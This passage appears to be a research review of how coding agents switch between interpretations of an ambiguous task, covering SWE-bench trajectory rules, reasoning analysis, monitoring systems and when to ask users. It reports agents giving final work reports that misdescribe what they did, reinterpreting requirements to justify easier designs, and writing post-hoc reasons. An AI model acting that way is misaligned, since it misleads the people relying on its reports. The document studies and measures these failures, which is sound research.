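*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to analyze 2,500 trajectories. Five combinations of harness and model attempted each SWE-bench Verified task once: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source harness OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The paper's program, TRACEPROBE, converts each trajectory into a sequence of standard actions, such as reading a file, writing to a file or running a command. It also labels a write "survived" if it is still there at the end, and "reverted" if a later write to the same file overwrote it.

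One of the rules, Tool Oscillation, fires if an agent goes through a read-write-read sequence on the same file at least twice and the write failed or was later overwritten each time. Another, Phase Oscillation, uses GPT-5.4 to label each step with a phase of work, such as planning, implementing or validating. It fires if the agent moves between the same two phases at least three times within six actions. The table shows the share of runs in which each rule fired. Difficulty is the time a human developer would need for the fix: under 15 minutes (easy), up to an hour (medium) or longer (hard).

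| Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| Phase Oscillation | 23.4% | 29.6% | 19.7% | 27.0% | 37.8% |

Both rules fired more often in failed runs, but failed runs also contain more hard tasks. Shu and colleagues give the number of runs at each difficulty level, which allows a rough correction. If Tool Oscillation fired equally often in resolved and failed runs of the same difficulty level, the mix of tasks would still make it fire in about 5.6% of resolved runs and 7.4% of failed ones. This 1.8-point difference is about half of the observed gap, and the fraction is similar for Phase Oscillation. The other half may also reflect difficulty, since three levels are a coarse measure of it.

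Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules, unchanged, to 1,330 runs on the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Tool Oscillation fired in 4.8% of these runs, or about 64. Their measure of the rule's link with success, whose values match an odds ratio, is above 1 when the rule fires more often in successful runs. It was 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.34 on SWE-Bench Pro. The second figure could easily be due to chance because so few runs triggered the rule. This result makes the rule a doubtful sign of failure in general, but it doesn't show that reversing edits helps on harder tasks.

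TRACEPROBE can label a write as reverted when the agent only improved it, because the rule does not require the agent to restore earlier code. For example, when the importer agent replaces its surname comparison with one of full names, the first write counts as reverted, although the change fixes a bug and leaves interpretation A in place. The rule also counts writes that failed and so changed no code, for instance because the text the agent wanted to replace was not in the file.

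Shu and colleagues recognize that rewriting is ambiguous, so their separate rule for rapid rewrites applies only if a successful run on the same task did not rewrite the file in the same way. When they compared failed runs with successful ones this way, the failed run's editing was less stable in 15% to 44% of pairs, depending on the agents compared. This measure of stability also counts repeated failed actions. In a related check, choosing a different successful run changed the verdict on editing stability in 22% of cases, because successful agents also differ in how much they rewrite.

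Phase Oscillation has even less to do with a change of interpretation. Most programmers would consider it careful work to edit, test, edit and test again, but this sequence triggers the rule because it switches between implementing and validating three times in four actions.

### Reaching the right code and losing the fix

An agent can undo its own edits without losing anything of value. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the harmful cases by comparing each run with the reference patch, the change that the human developers made. They did 3,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using the SWE-agent harness and seven models from the GPT-5 and Qwen3 families. In 914 runs, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the reference patch changes but still submitted a wrong patch. They classed 363 of these (39.7%) as coherence collapse, meaning the agent abandoned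 or broke its own progress.

There are two sub-types:

- **Confused Thrashing** (266 runs) means that the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits remained in the final patch.
- **Near-Correct Corrupted** (97 runs) means that the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and then overwrote it or broke it with a later edit.

The program that sorted the runs used a looser test than these descriptions suggest. It measured what share of the reference patch's deleted lines appeared in the agent's edits, and what share of the patch's added text the agent reproduced. If both shares exceeded half, it labeled the run Near-Correct Corrupted. It labeled a run Confused Thrashing if there was little overlap and the agent had edited the right file at least three times. As Kim and colleagues state the rule, neither step checks whether the agent kept its edits. An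 agent that built the wrong fix over three edits to that file and kept them all would therefore count as thrashing.

A second researcher read 100 of the trajectories without seeing the program's labels, and the researcher's broad category (coherence collapse, another kind of wrong fix, or no edit) matched the program's in 90% of cases. In all ten mismatches, the researcher classed the run as a collapse and the program had not. With slightly different thresholds, the share of failures classed as collapses ranged from 36% to 56%. On a second benchmark with tasks in four programming languages, collapses made up 32.3% of 455 comparable failures.

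The two sub-types relate differently to run length. Confused Thrashing accounted for 10.5% of the shortest quarter of the 914 failures and 52.9% of the longest quarter. Part of this increase follows from the rule, because an agent needs time to make three edits. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may have run longer because they were thrashing, so the figures don't show that long runs cause thrashing.

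Near-Correct Corrupted failures, in which an agent makes a near-correct edit and then spoils it, made up about 10% to 11% of failures in every quarter. The median gap between the two edits was six steps, so the agent had probably not lost the fix to compaction. Long runs do not seem to be necessary for these failures.

One trajectory in the study's appendix shows how an agent can undo its own fix without changing its interpretation of the task. In Django, the web framework, a text field always received a check on its maximum length, even when it had no maximum. The reference patch adds the check only if a maximum exists. Qwen3-32B made this change at turn 34. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same change again by replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the original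 error. Both edits were meant to produce the same behaviour, and the agent seems not to have recognised that the fix was already in place.

In a Confused Thrashing example, an agent using GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. It found the right function and wrote code for extracting the month and day, which did not address the problem. It then rewrote the handling of the year but left out the rule for choosing the century. Two further edits failed because the text it tried to replace had already changed. It finally submitted a change to an unrelated file for database migrations. The agent abandoned its approach and did not return to it, so the run is closer to goal drift than to oscillation.

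### Saving a correct patch before the agent breaks it

The 97 "near-correct" intermediate edits varied widely in how closely they matched the reference patches. Kim and colleagues compared them piece by piece and found 5 exact matches, 25 close ones, 66 partial ones and one that did not match. In the five exact cases, which include the Django text field, the agent had written the same fix as the developers and later undid it.

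One proposed fix is a checkpoint that saves an edit as soon as it passes the tests and prevents the agent from changing it afterwards. To test the idea, the five edits were taken unchanged from the trajectories and each applied to the original code. All five passed the benchmark's tests, so a checkpoint at the right moment would have turned five failures into successes.

However, the result was almost guaranteed, because an edit that matches the reference patch should pass the tests written for that patch. The researchers did not rerun the agents with the checkpoint in place, so the result confirms that these agents had solved their tasks but does not show whether a checkpoint could have recognized the solution at the time. The researchers estimate that the simplest checkpoint, which runs the relevant tests after every edit to the right area, would need 10 to 40 times as many test runs. It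 would also need tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The benchmark includes such tests, but someone with a new ticket usually has to write them.

Even if a checkpoint rescued all 30 exact and close matches, fewer than 1% of the 3,500 runs would have a different result.

A checkpoint can make matters worse when the ticket is ambiguous. The importer agent's test only counts customers, so the code passes it at step 3 under interpretation A. A checkpoint would save that version and prevent the later switches, which is the right result if the user wanted A but locks in the wrong interpretation if the user wanted B. The policy that Gao and colleagues tested, which keeps the last version known to be good, has the same weakness because it relies on the tests to determine which versions are good.

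### Taking an edit back after a test fails

Some reversals are the correct response to evidence. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 4,000 trajectories for what they call EditReversion, in which an agent reverts an edit it had successfully applied. The trajectories came from SWE-agent and OpenHands, another open-source harness, each run on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-Small and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers found the pattern by reading a sample of the trajectories, then wrote a program to search for it in the rest. They chart its frequency for each combination of agent and model, and report that it was more common in unresolved runs.

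In one example, DeepSeek-V3 edits a file at step 14, the tests fail at steps 15 and 16, and the agent restores the original file at step 17. The test failures explain the reversal, which may not have involved any change in the agent's idea of the task. An agent that kept the edit despite the failures would avoid this pattern but probably do worse.

Liu and colleagues also tested a monitor that detects problems while the agent works, including repeated cycles of actions. When it detects such a cycle, it discards the latest step and prompts the agent to summarize what is failing and "choose one decisive next step". The researchers selected 86 runs with persistent problems of this kind that used DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 or Devstral. With the monitor, the share of runs containing repeated cycles fell from 100% to between 0% and 9%, and the number of solved tasks rose from about 9 to about 19.

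The gain in solved tasks is probably smaller than it looks, because without the monitor a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all of its repeated problem runs, while with the monitor one success was enough. The repeated cycles are also a different problem from oscillation. In one of the study's trajectories, the agent tried and failed 183 times to edit the same file, with no sign that it had changed its interpretation of the task. The monitor's advice could still help an agent that keeps reopening a decision, but taking "one decisive step" is as likely to commit it to the wrong interpretation as to the right one.

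### Code that disappears and comes back

An agent that returns to an abandoned interpretation will often restore code it had removed. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) count these restorations directly. They had Codex and Claude Code refactor 60 small Java programs, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. Fifty of the programs implement well-known algorithms, and ten are highly graded student assignments. A model simulated a user who asked for further refactoring ten times in a row but could never say what to change or why. With five models, this produced 3,000 turns.

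The researchers compare the program after each turn with earlier versions and list its named parts, such as classes and methods. Let N(t) be the set of parts present after turn t, with N(0) the original program. Their first measure counts parts that the agent added and later removed:

S₄ = Σ |(N(t−1) \ N(t)) \ N(0)|,

where the sum runs over all turns, and the backslash means "without". Their second measure counts parts that were present, then absent, then present again:

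S₅ is the number of parts n that are in N(i), not in N(j), and in N(k) again, for some i < j < k.

This second formula is close to the definition of a return, but it uses the presence of a method instead of an interpretation. The program is also meant to detect a part that comes back under a new name.

On the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 added an average of 47.9 parts per program and removed 13.0 of them. The average number removed was 7.8 for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5. The models restored deleted parts much less often. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average, at 1.32 per program, while each Claude model averaged 0.02, or one part across all fifty programs. These averages don't show how many runs included such reversals, and one chaotic run could account for many of them.

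The reversals that Jiang and colleagues call oscillation are changes of design, because refactoring is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. They did not check whether the behaviour stayed the same. They also chose a worst case, in which the user asks ten times for improvements to clean code and the agent can do little except undo its earlier choices or refuse.

Another result from the same study comes closer to an unexplained reversal. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at turn 3.2 on average, earlier than any other model. When the user kept asking, it resumed editing, and the lines it changed after that first stop added up to 6.7 times the length of the original program. The repeated request contained no new information about the code, but the agent could infer from it that the user was still not satisfied, so it had some reason to resume.

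Comparing whole methods misses most of the edits inside them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) uses a finer rule for two agents that take turns on the same code. It counts a redo when one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the next turn restores them. The agents often mistook each other's edits for failed attempts at their own task, when the edits served a separate requirement. A single agent could plausibly make the same mistake about its own code after compaction, if it can still see the edit but not the reason for it.

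### Repeated edits with and without testing

How much an agent rewrites may matter less than whether it gathers new information between versions. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on 98 dependent tasks across seven open-source projects. Each task started from the code the agent had left behind. Agents that explored the code and tested their changes sustained their progress best. Blind trial and error and editing without verification both accelerated failure.

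Counts of reversed edits ignore this difference, since an agent that tests between versions and one that guesses can leave the same edits behind.

*SWE-Milestone* also measures a kind of loss that leaves no reversed edit. For each task, Deng and colleagues count the tests that the agent made pass (fixed) and the tests that used to pass but no longer do (broken), and calculate

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

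As the projects progressed, agents kept implementing new features at a nearly constant rate, but precision levelled off because they kept breaking features that had worked. The best overall score was 38%, compared with more than 80% when agents attempted the tasks separately on correct code. These breakages are not a count of agents undoing their own edits, because an agent can break a feature by adding code elsewhere, and some of the broken features belonged to the original project.

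### Two rules applied to the importer log

The importer log shows a clear case of oscillation, but Tool Oscillation would not detect it. The rule requires two cycles of reading, writing and reading again. The agent reads the importer's source at step 1, writes to it at steps 2, 4 and 5, and reads it again at step 6. That is one cycle at most, because the agent doesn't reread the file between writes. If it had also reread the file just before step 5, the rule would have found two cycles, each with an overwritten write in the middle. The agent would have switched interpretations the same way in both cases, so whether the rule detects the oscillation depends on how often the agent rereads its code.

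The redo rule works better here if it treats each step of a single agent as a turn. The lines that skip an existing customer appear in the CSV function at step 2, disappear at step 5 and return at step 6. If there are at least three of these lines and the agent writes them the same way again, the rule fires at step 6, when the agent returns to interpretation A. The measure of Jiang and colleagues would not detect this, because the CSV and JSON functions exist throughout and all the changes are inside them.

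An example of a false positive would be an agent that holds interpretation A throughout but has trouble recognizing existing customers. It reads the file, writes code that compares surnames, and sees a test fail because Luis Ruiz is missing. It reads the file again and changes the code to compare full names. The next test fails because a second record has appeared for "ana ruiz" in lower case, so the agent reads the file a third time and makes the comparison ignore capitals. Tool Oscillation flags this run because two writes were overwritten and each has a read on either side. But the agent never changed its mind about what to do with a repeated customer, and it made each revision in response to a new test result.

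The redo rule does not flag that run because no earlier version comes back. But it has its own false positives. For example, an agent may temporarily remove its change to check whether a test already failed on the original code, then restore it. The rule flags this even though the agent's plan has not changed.

As an example of a miss, suppose the importer also has a function for XML files. Without learning anything new between edits, the agent makes the CSV function skip existing customers, the JSON function overwrite them, and the XML function skip them again. It has gone from A to B and back to A, but neither rule detects this because each edit is in a different function and all of them survive. This run is arguably worse for the user than the one in the log, because nothing in the editing history looks unusual.

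| Run | Does the agent oscillate? | Tool Oscillation | Redo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer log | Yes | Does not fire | Fires |
| Improving the name comparison under A | No | Fires | Does not fire |
| Skip for CSV, overwrite for JSON, skip for XML | Yes | Does not fire | Does not fire |

### From reversed edits to a rate of oscillation

A short formula relates these counts to the frequency of oscillation. Let f be the share of runs in which a rule fires, q the share of those runs that really contain an oscillation, and m the share of the other runs that contain one. The share of all runs with an oscillation is then

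o = fq + (1 − f)m.

The Tool Oscillation rule flags 6.0% of all of Shu and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified. If one in ten of the flagged runs oscillates and no others do, the true oscillation rate is 0.6%. If half of the flagged runs and 5% of the rest oscillate, it is 7.7%. Nobody has measured what share of flagged or unflagged runs oscillate for any of these rules, so 6.0% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on oscillation. The same is true of the 39.7% figure in *Coherence Collapse*, which also excludes every successful run.

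Oscillation could be considerably more common on long, vague tickets than on SWE-bench Verified, even if the rate of reversed edits were the same. Human reviewers screened the benchmark's issues and removed those they considered too vague, so the agents had less reason than usual to switch between interpretations. Most of the fixes are also short. Newer models may also behave differently. In the refactoring study, GPT-5.5 removed far fewer of its own additions than GPT-5.4.

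The counts show that agents regularly overwrite their own work and sometimes discard a fix they needed. They also help researchers choose which runs to read. Runs with restored lines are a sensible place to start looking for oscillation, because restoring code at least resembles returning to an earlier interpretation of the task.

Estimating how often oscillation occurs would require a second sample, drawn from the runs that the rule did not flag. The size of this sample matters because most runs are unflagged. If a reader examined 300 of them and found no oscillation, the share of unflagged runs with oscillation could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In both samples, the reader would have to work out which interpretation guided each edit, and the agent's reasoning is often better evidence of this than the code.

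## Detecting a change of interpretation in an agent's reasoning

If an agent writes an importer that skips repeated rows from CSV and XML files but overwrites them from JSON files, it may have switched interpretations twice. It may also have held one interpretation throughout, for instance that the JSON files come from a newer system with more reliable contact details. The edits and their order would be the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only if the agent's reasoning, plans or messages show how it understood the task.

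### What the records contain

Reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, is the most detailed record of how an agent interprets its task. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro with four open-weight models, the newest from September 2026. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to extract every claim about the task that someone could check against the repository, the task description or library documentation. An average run contained 191 such claims, of which about 61 concerned what the task required. In the last tenth of a run, when agents check their work before submitting it, claims about requirements made up half of the checkable text, so an observer can still look for a change of interpretation at that stage.

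Wang and colleagues used only open-weight models because commercial models typically hide their raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's API documentation on reasoning, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on current Claude models they have to request it. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's saved session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. The signature is an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only Anthropic can read. OpenAI's API likewise lets developers pass reasoning back to the model without being able to read it.

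Like a summary written at compaction, a summary of reasoning can omit which interpretation the agent chose. Several current Claude models can also write a progress update before a tool call to tell the person watching what they found and what they will do next, and they might well name an interpretation there. But developers receive only a summary of these updates, and the models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where an agent has the most chances to switch interpretations.

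The agent, too, can lose access to its reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 and later models do, unless the session moves to a different model family. After such a move, the agent still has its earlier edits and messages but not the reasoning behind them, much as after compaction. A change of model is therefore one possible cause to check when an agent switches interpretation.

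Final messages are easy to obtain but unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which agents' claims to have finished often did not match the state of the work. The importer agent's final report also does not match its work, because it describes only interpretation A.

### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

Agents may write reasons that have no influence on what they do. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites 2025 work by Barez and colleagues in which agents' plans and reasons for using tools could be plausible after-the-fact justifications. This is less of a problem for detecting a switch than for explaining one. If the importer agent was going to overwrite the record anyway and made up a reason, the reason still correctly identifies interpretation B, but it may not explain why the agent left A.

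To detect a switch, an observer mainly needs the agent's stated decisions to match its actions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured this match in simulated poker. When agents stated their decision in a marked field, they acted differently in only 0.7% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% with DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead extracted the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. The agents' decisions often did not follow from their reasoning. These rates may not carry over to coding, because a poker decision leads to a single action, while an interpretation has to guide many edits. Still, the results suggest giving more weight to an agent's stated decisions than to its reasoning.

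Wang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims in the agents' reasoning. When they replayed each run to just before submission and corrected the claim, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. This is consistent with the false claim causing the defect, but learning a relevant fact about the code might help an agent fix a defect whatever its cause.

Sometimes an agent states a change of interpretation outright. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a method that repairs failed fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered changing only the failed fields. It then chose a design that could overwrite the other fields, called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and reinterpreted the phrase to fit. Its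 code failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang had agents report, before writing any code, where they had considered a choice that met a requirement and then leaned towards one that did not. Across 113 tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 such cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227. The agents had reinterpreted the requirement in 36 and 77 of these cases, respectively, and in most of the rest they had narrowed its scope or lowered the standard. Two other models labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where the two disagreed. An agent may have considered the first choice only in passing, so these figures are not counts of switches.

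### Conflicts that an agent notices and ignores

Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *Strained Coherence*, built a detector for a specific pattern in agents' reasoning. Strained coherence occurs when an agent

- explicitly acknowledges a conflict, such as one between a tool's output and its plan, and
- goes on to act without resolving it.

An agent can resolve a conflict by gathering information to settle it, arguing for one side, or revising its plan to accommodate both. In one run, the agent had to reconstruct a causal diagram in which a variable U had no causes. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing to U, and the agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint". It then reversed the arrows without examining why the analysis had produced them.

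The detector is a prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that contains the definition, rules for borderline cases and worked examples. The model reads a whole trajectory and quotes each acknowledgement and the action that followed, along with the type of conflict and a confidence score. Pandya and colleagues ran the detector on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.

| Agent's model | Runs | Failed when flagged | Failed when not flagged | p |
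|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0.003 |
| Gemma4-31B | 43 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 0.31 |

The Gemma difference could easily be chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no reasoning for the detector to analyze, which partly explains the weaker result. On the Qwen runs, counting words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" predicted failure almost as well as the detector did. Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 that the detector flagged. In failed runs, the first flag typically came after more than 80% of the run.

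Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the detector's flags with human judgements. Their results show that the flags predict failure, at least for Qwen, but the detector may be responding to something other than a change of interpretation, such as general self-doubt or task difficulty.

Even a perfect detector of strained coherence would miss the oscillation in the importer log. The definition excludes unexplained changes of direction. At step 4, the agent starts overwriting records without mentioning its earlier decision to skip them, so it acknowledges no conflict. At step 6, it notes that overwriting replaces stored data and goes back to skipping, which counts as arguing for one side. Strained coherence is closer to lock-in, as when an agent notes that a failing test contradicts its interpretation but continues anyway.

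### Monitoring agents in production

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) monitored coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. They read hundreds of runs that users had disliked and sorted the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops, in which the agent repeats actions or edits without progress. In tool call failures, the agent repeatedly calls tools incorrectly. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 classify nearly 43,000 runs, requiring at least 80% of the runs it flagged to be real cases. The table shows how often it flagged each problem, with separate figures for two of the agents' models.

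| Problem | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Any of these | 29.2% | | |

None of these categories is oscillation. Skipping and overwriting both comply with the importer ticket, so an agent that alternates between them breaks no explicit instruction. Its repeated edits to the same file might count as a loop, but so might repeated attempts to implement a single interpretation.

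Wink, the monitoring system, checks a run every few steps. If it detects a problem, it adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. A model that reviewed up to 15 subsequent steps judged that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one correction and 79.1% of runs with several. These rates have no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues note that agents sometimes recovered before a delayed correction arrived. In a separate experiment with a comparison group, Wink detected problems in 15.1% of its checks when it issued corrections and 18.6% when it only monitored, so corrections helped, but far less than the recovery rates suggest.

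A test for recovery from oscillation would also need to cover more than 15 steps. With a 15-step limit, an agent that returned to its first interpretation after 40 steps would count as recovered.

### Reading the next operation from a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for its intentions without relying on what it writes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The prompt listed two to four operations for the model to program in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current position) whose output represents the next operation. They added up these heads' outputs at a single token and inserted the sum into a separate run of the same model, which had been asked to describe the operation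 and had no access to the original task.

The description matched the code that followed in about 60% of cases when the reading came from the end of the preceding line, and in over 90% when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the implementation. Inserting the same signal into a C++ program usually made the model write the same operation in C++, so the signal represents more than the next few words of Python.

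The model seems to repeatedly work out its current goal from the task description. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed which description a broader set of 250 heads could read, the model switched to the other description's next operation in about 94% of cases. If agents also resolve ambiguities by repeatedly going back to the task description, they might interpret an ambiguous ticket differently at different points. The experiments do not test this, because the prompt specified every operation.

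This is also the main reason the method cannot yet detect interpretations. It identifies which of several stated operations comes next, whereas a detector for the importer would have to distinguish two unstated meanings of one request. The scoring is too coarse for that, because it counted a description as correct if it matched a nontrivial part of the code. "Handles customers who already exist" could count as correct for either A or B. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the readings identified the rule in only 36% of cases on average, across 39 kinds of rule. The readings also predict only the next few lines of a short program, and nobody has tried them on a run with hundreds of tool calls.

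### A proposed procedure for counting oscillation

For now, people will have to read the runs. The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. Before reading any run, list the interpretations that the ticket allows. For each pair, write down an input on which they require different results. Add the labels "none yet", "other" and "unclear".
2. Read the run in order, without knowing whether it succeeded. Label each reasoning step, message and edit separately, counting only interpretations that the agent adopts.
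3. Combine these labels into one label per step, which estimates z(t). A step with no label of its own keeps the previous one. If the reasoning and the edit conflict, mark the step "unclear".
4. Leave out unclear steps and merge neighbouring steps with the same label.
5. Count the switches and returns.
6. For each switch, check whether any new instruction or tool result in N(t) favours the new interpretation. Someone who has not read the agent's reasons should judge this, since a confident argument can look like evidence.
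7. Have a second person repeat the labelling independently, and report how well the two agree.

Software for some of this already exists. *Annotrace* (2026) is a tool for labelling agents' runs step by step. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to label the intent behind each reasoning step and reply. The labels in that prompt describe stages of work, so the list of interpretations would have to replace them.

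Applied to the importer log, the procedure gives the following labels.

| Step | Reasoning or message | Edit | z(t) | New evidence at a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | none yet | |
| 2 | A | CSV skips | A | |
| 3 | | Adds a test | A | |
| 4 | B | JSON overwrites | B | A passing test that fits both A and B |
| 5 | | CSV overwrites | B | |
| 6 | A | CSV skips | A | A passing test that fits both A and B |
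| 7 | A | | A | |

Merging adjacent steps that have the same interpretation leaves A, B, A. The agent switches from A to B at step 4 and returns to A at step 6. Both switches are unexplained, so the run counts as one oscillation.

A labeller who can't see the agent's reasoning might infer a third interpretation, C, under which CSV files should be skipped and JSON files overwritten. The code fits C after step 4, B after step 5 and C again after step 6. The labeller would still find that the agent returned to an earlier interpretation, but would date the first switch one step late and wrongly conclude that the agent had held C.

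A single labelling error can make an agent appear to return to an earlier interpretation. If the agent follows interpretation A throughout and a labeller marks one step in the middle as B, the sequence becomes A, B, A. In a run with 30 labelled steps and a 1% chance of error at each, this happens about a quarter of the time. Both labellers should therefore reread every apparent switch before counting it.

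Simple percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people label 100 runs, each finds oscillation in two, and they agree on only one of these. They agree on 98 runs overall, mostly because oscillation is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.961, so κ ≈ 0.49, which is only moderate. Wang and colleagues reached a κ of 0.94 when two of them labelled 143 claims from ten reasoning steps. Their labels, such as "claim about existing code" or "claim about requirements", are probably easier to apply than labels for which interpretation guides an edit.

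### Why most alarms could be false

Reading every run by hand is expensive, so researchers will want an automatic detector. Suppose one flags 90% of the runs that oscillate (s = 0.9) and 5% of those that do not (a = 0.05). If a share b of all runs oscillate, the share of alarms that are correct is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)a).

| Runs that oscillate | Correct alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are correct |
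|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a rate of 1%, most of its alarms are false because 99 times as many runs can trigger a false alarm as a true one.

The 94% figure for strained coherence depends on the base rate in the same way, since 64% of the Qwen runs failed. The detector flagged 15 of the 28 failures and 1 of the 16 successes. If these rates held where only 10% of runs fail, about 49% of flagged runs would be failures. This estimate is uncertain because, with only 16 successful runs, the true false alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 30%.

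Wink's standard of 80% correct flags is easier to meet for common problems. If exactly 80% of its classifier's flags for ignored instructions were correct, the classifier wrongly flagged at least 3.7% of the runs without that problem. If a detector had that false alarm rate and caught every case of a behaviour found in 1% of runs, only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

A detector whose flags are correct only 15% of the time is a poor basis for interrupting agents. A false warning that an agent has changed its interpretation could make it reconsider a sound decision. The detector is much more useful for research, because finding 90 oscillations requires reading only the 585 flagged runs instead of all 10,000.

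The number of alarms is still not a measure of how common oscillation is. In the 1% row, the detector flags 5.85% of runs, almost six times the true rate. If f is the share of runs it flags, researchers can correct for its errors with

b = (f − a) / (s − a).

With the numbers above, this gives 1%. But if the false alarm rate were 5.5%, the same 5.85% would mean that only 0.4% of runs oscillate. Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 hand-labelled runs without oscillation. It would usually take less work to read the flagged runs and a sample of the others, as with counts of reversed edits.

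## When a coding agent should ask the user what was meant

Asking the user can settle which interpretation is right before the agent builds on it, whereas a detector flags a switch only after the agent has built on two. If the importer agent asks before step 2 whether a repeated row should replace the stored record, and the user says no, the agent has only one interpretation left. Studies of such questions measure whether the finished code passes tests or whether the agent asked the right things. None of them counts switches, so they are relevant to oscillation only as evidence of how well answers remove ambiguity.

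### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the expected cost of building the wrong behaviour exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. For the importer, let u be the probability that the user wants interpretation A (skip the row). Let L(A) be the cost of building A when the user wanted B, L(B) the cost of building B when the user wanted A, and c the cost of an interruption. Without asking, the agent does best to build whichever interpretation has the lower expected cost, so a question is worthwhile if

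min[(1 − u) L(A), u L(B)] > c.

Wrongly overwriting records does more harm than wrongly skipping rows. If the importer wrongly skips rows, the new phone numbers are still in the files, and someone can correct the code and import them again. If it wrongly overwrites records, the old numbers are gone, and staff have to restore a backup or ring the customers. Suppose fixing skipped rows takes 60 minutes, fixing overwritten records takes 600, and asking the user takes five (all invented figures).

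| Probability that the user wants A (skip) | Expected cost of skipping | Expected cost of overwriting | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 minutes | 570 minutes | No, it should skip |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 480 minutes | Yes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 300 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 57 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 59.7 minutes | 3 minutes | No, it should overwrite |

An agent that is 95% sure of its interpretation should go ahead if it thinks the user wants skipping, but should still ask if it thinks the user wants overwriting, because a 5% chance of destroying good data means losing 30 minutes on average. It would have to be more than 99% sure the user wants overwriting before guessing took less time on average than asking.

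This calculation assumes that the agent keeps to its choice. An agent that might reopen the choice has more to gain from asking. In the earlier illustration, an agent that chose six times, with a 95% chance of picking A each time, switched 0.48 times on average. At ten minutes of rework per switch, that adds about five minutes to the three minutes in the first row, enough to make asking worthwhile. This total leaves out the runs that end on overwriting.

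The hard part is estimating u. An agent could sample several programs and count how often it picks A, but this measures the model's tendencies rather than what the user wants. A model that has settled on one interpretation would appear certain and never ask, however ambiguous the ticket. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues choose questions for tool-calling agents with a method that separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions.

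### OpenAI's guidance and what agents do by default

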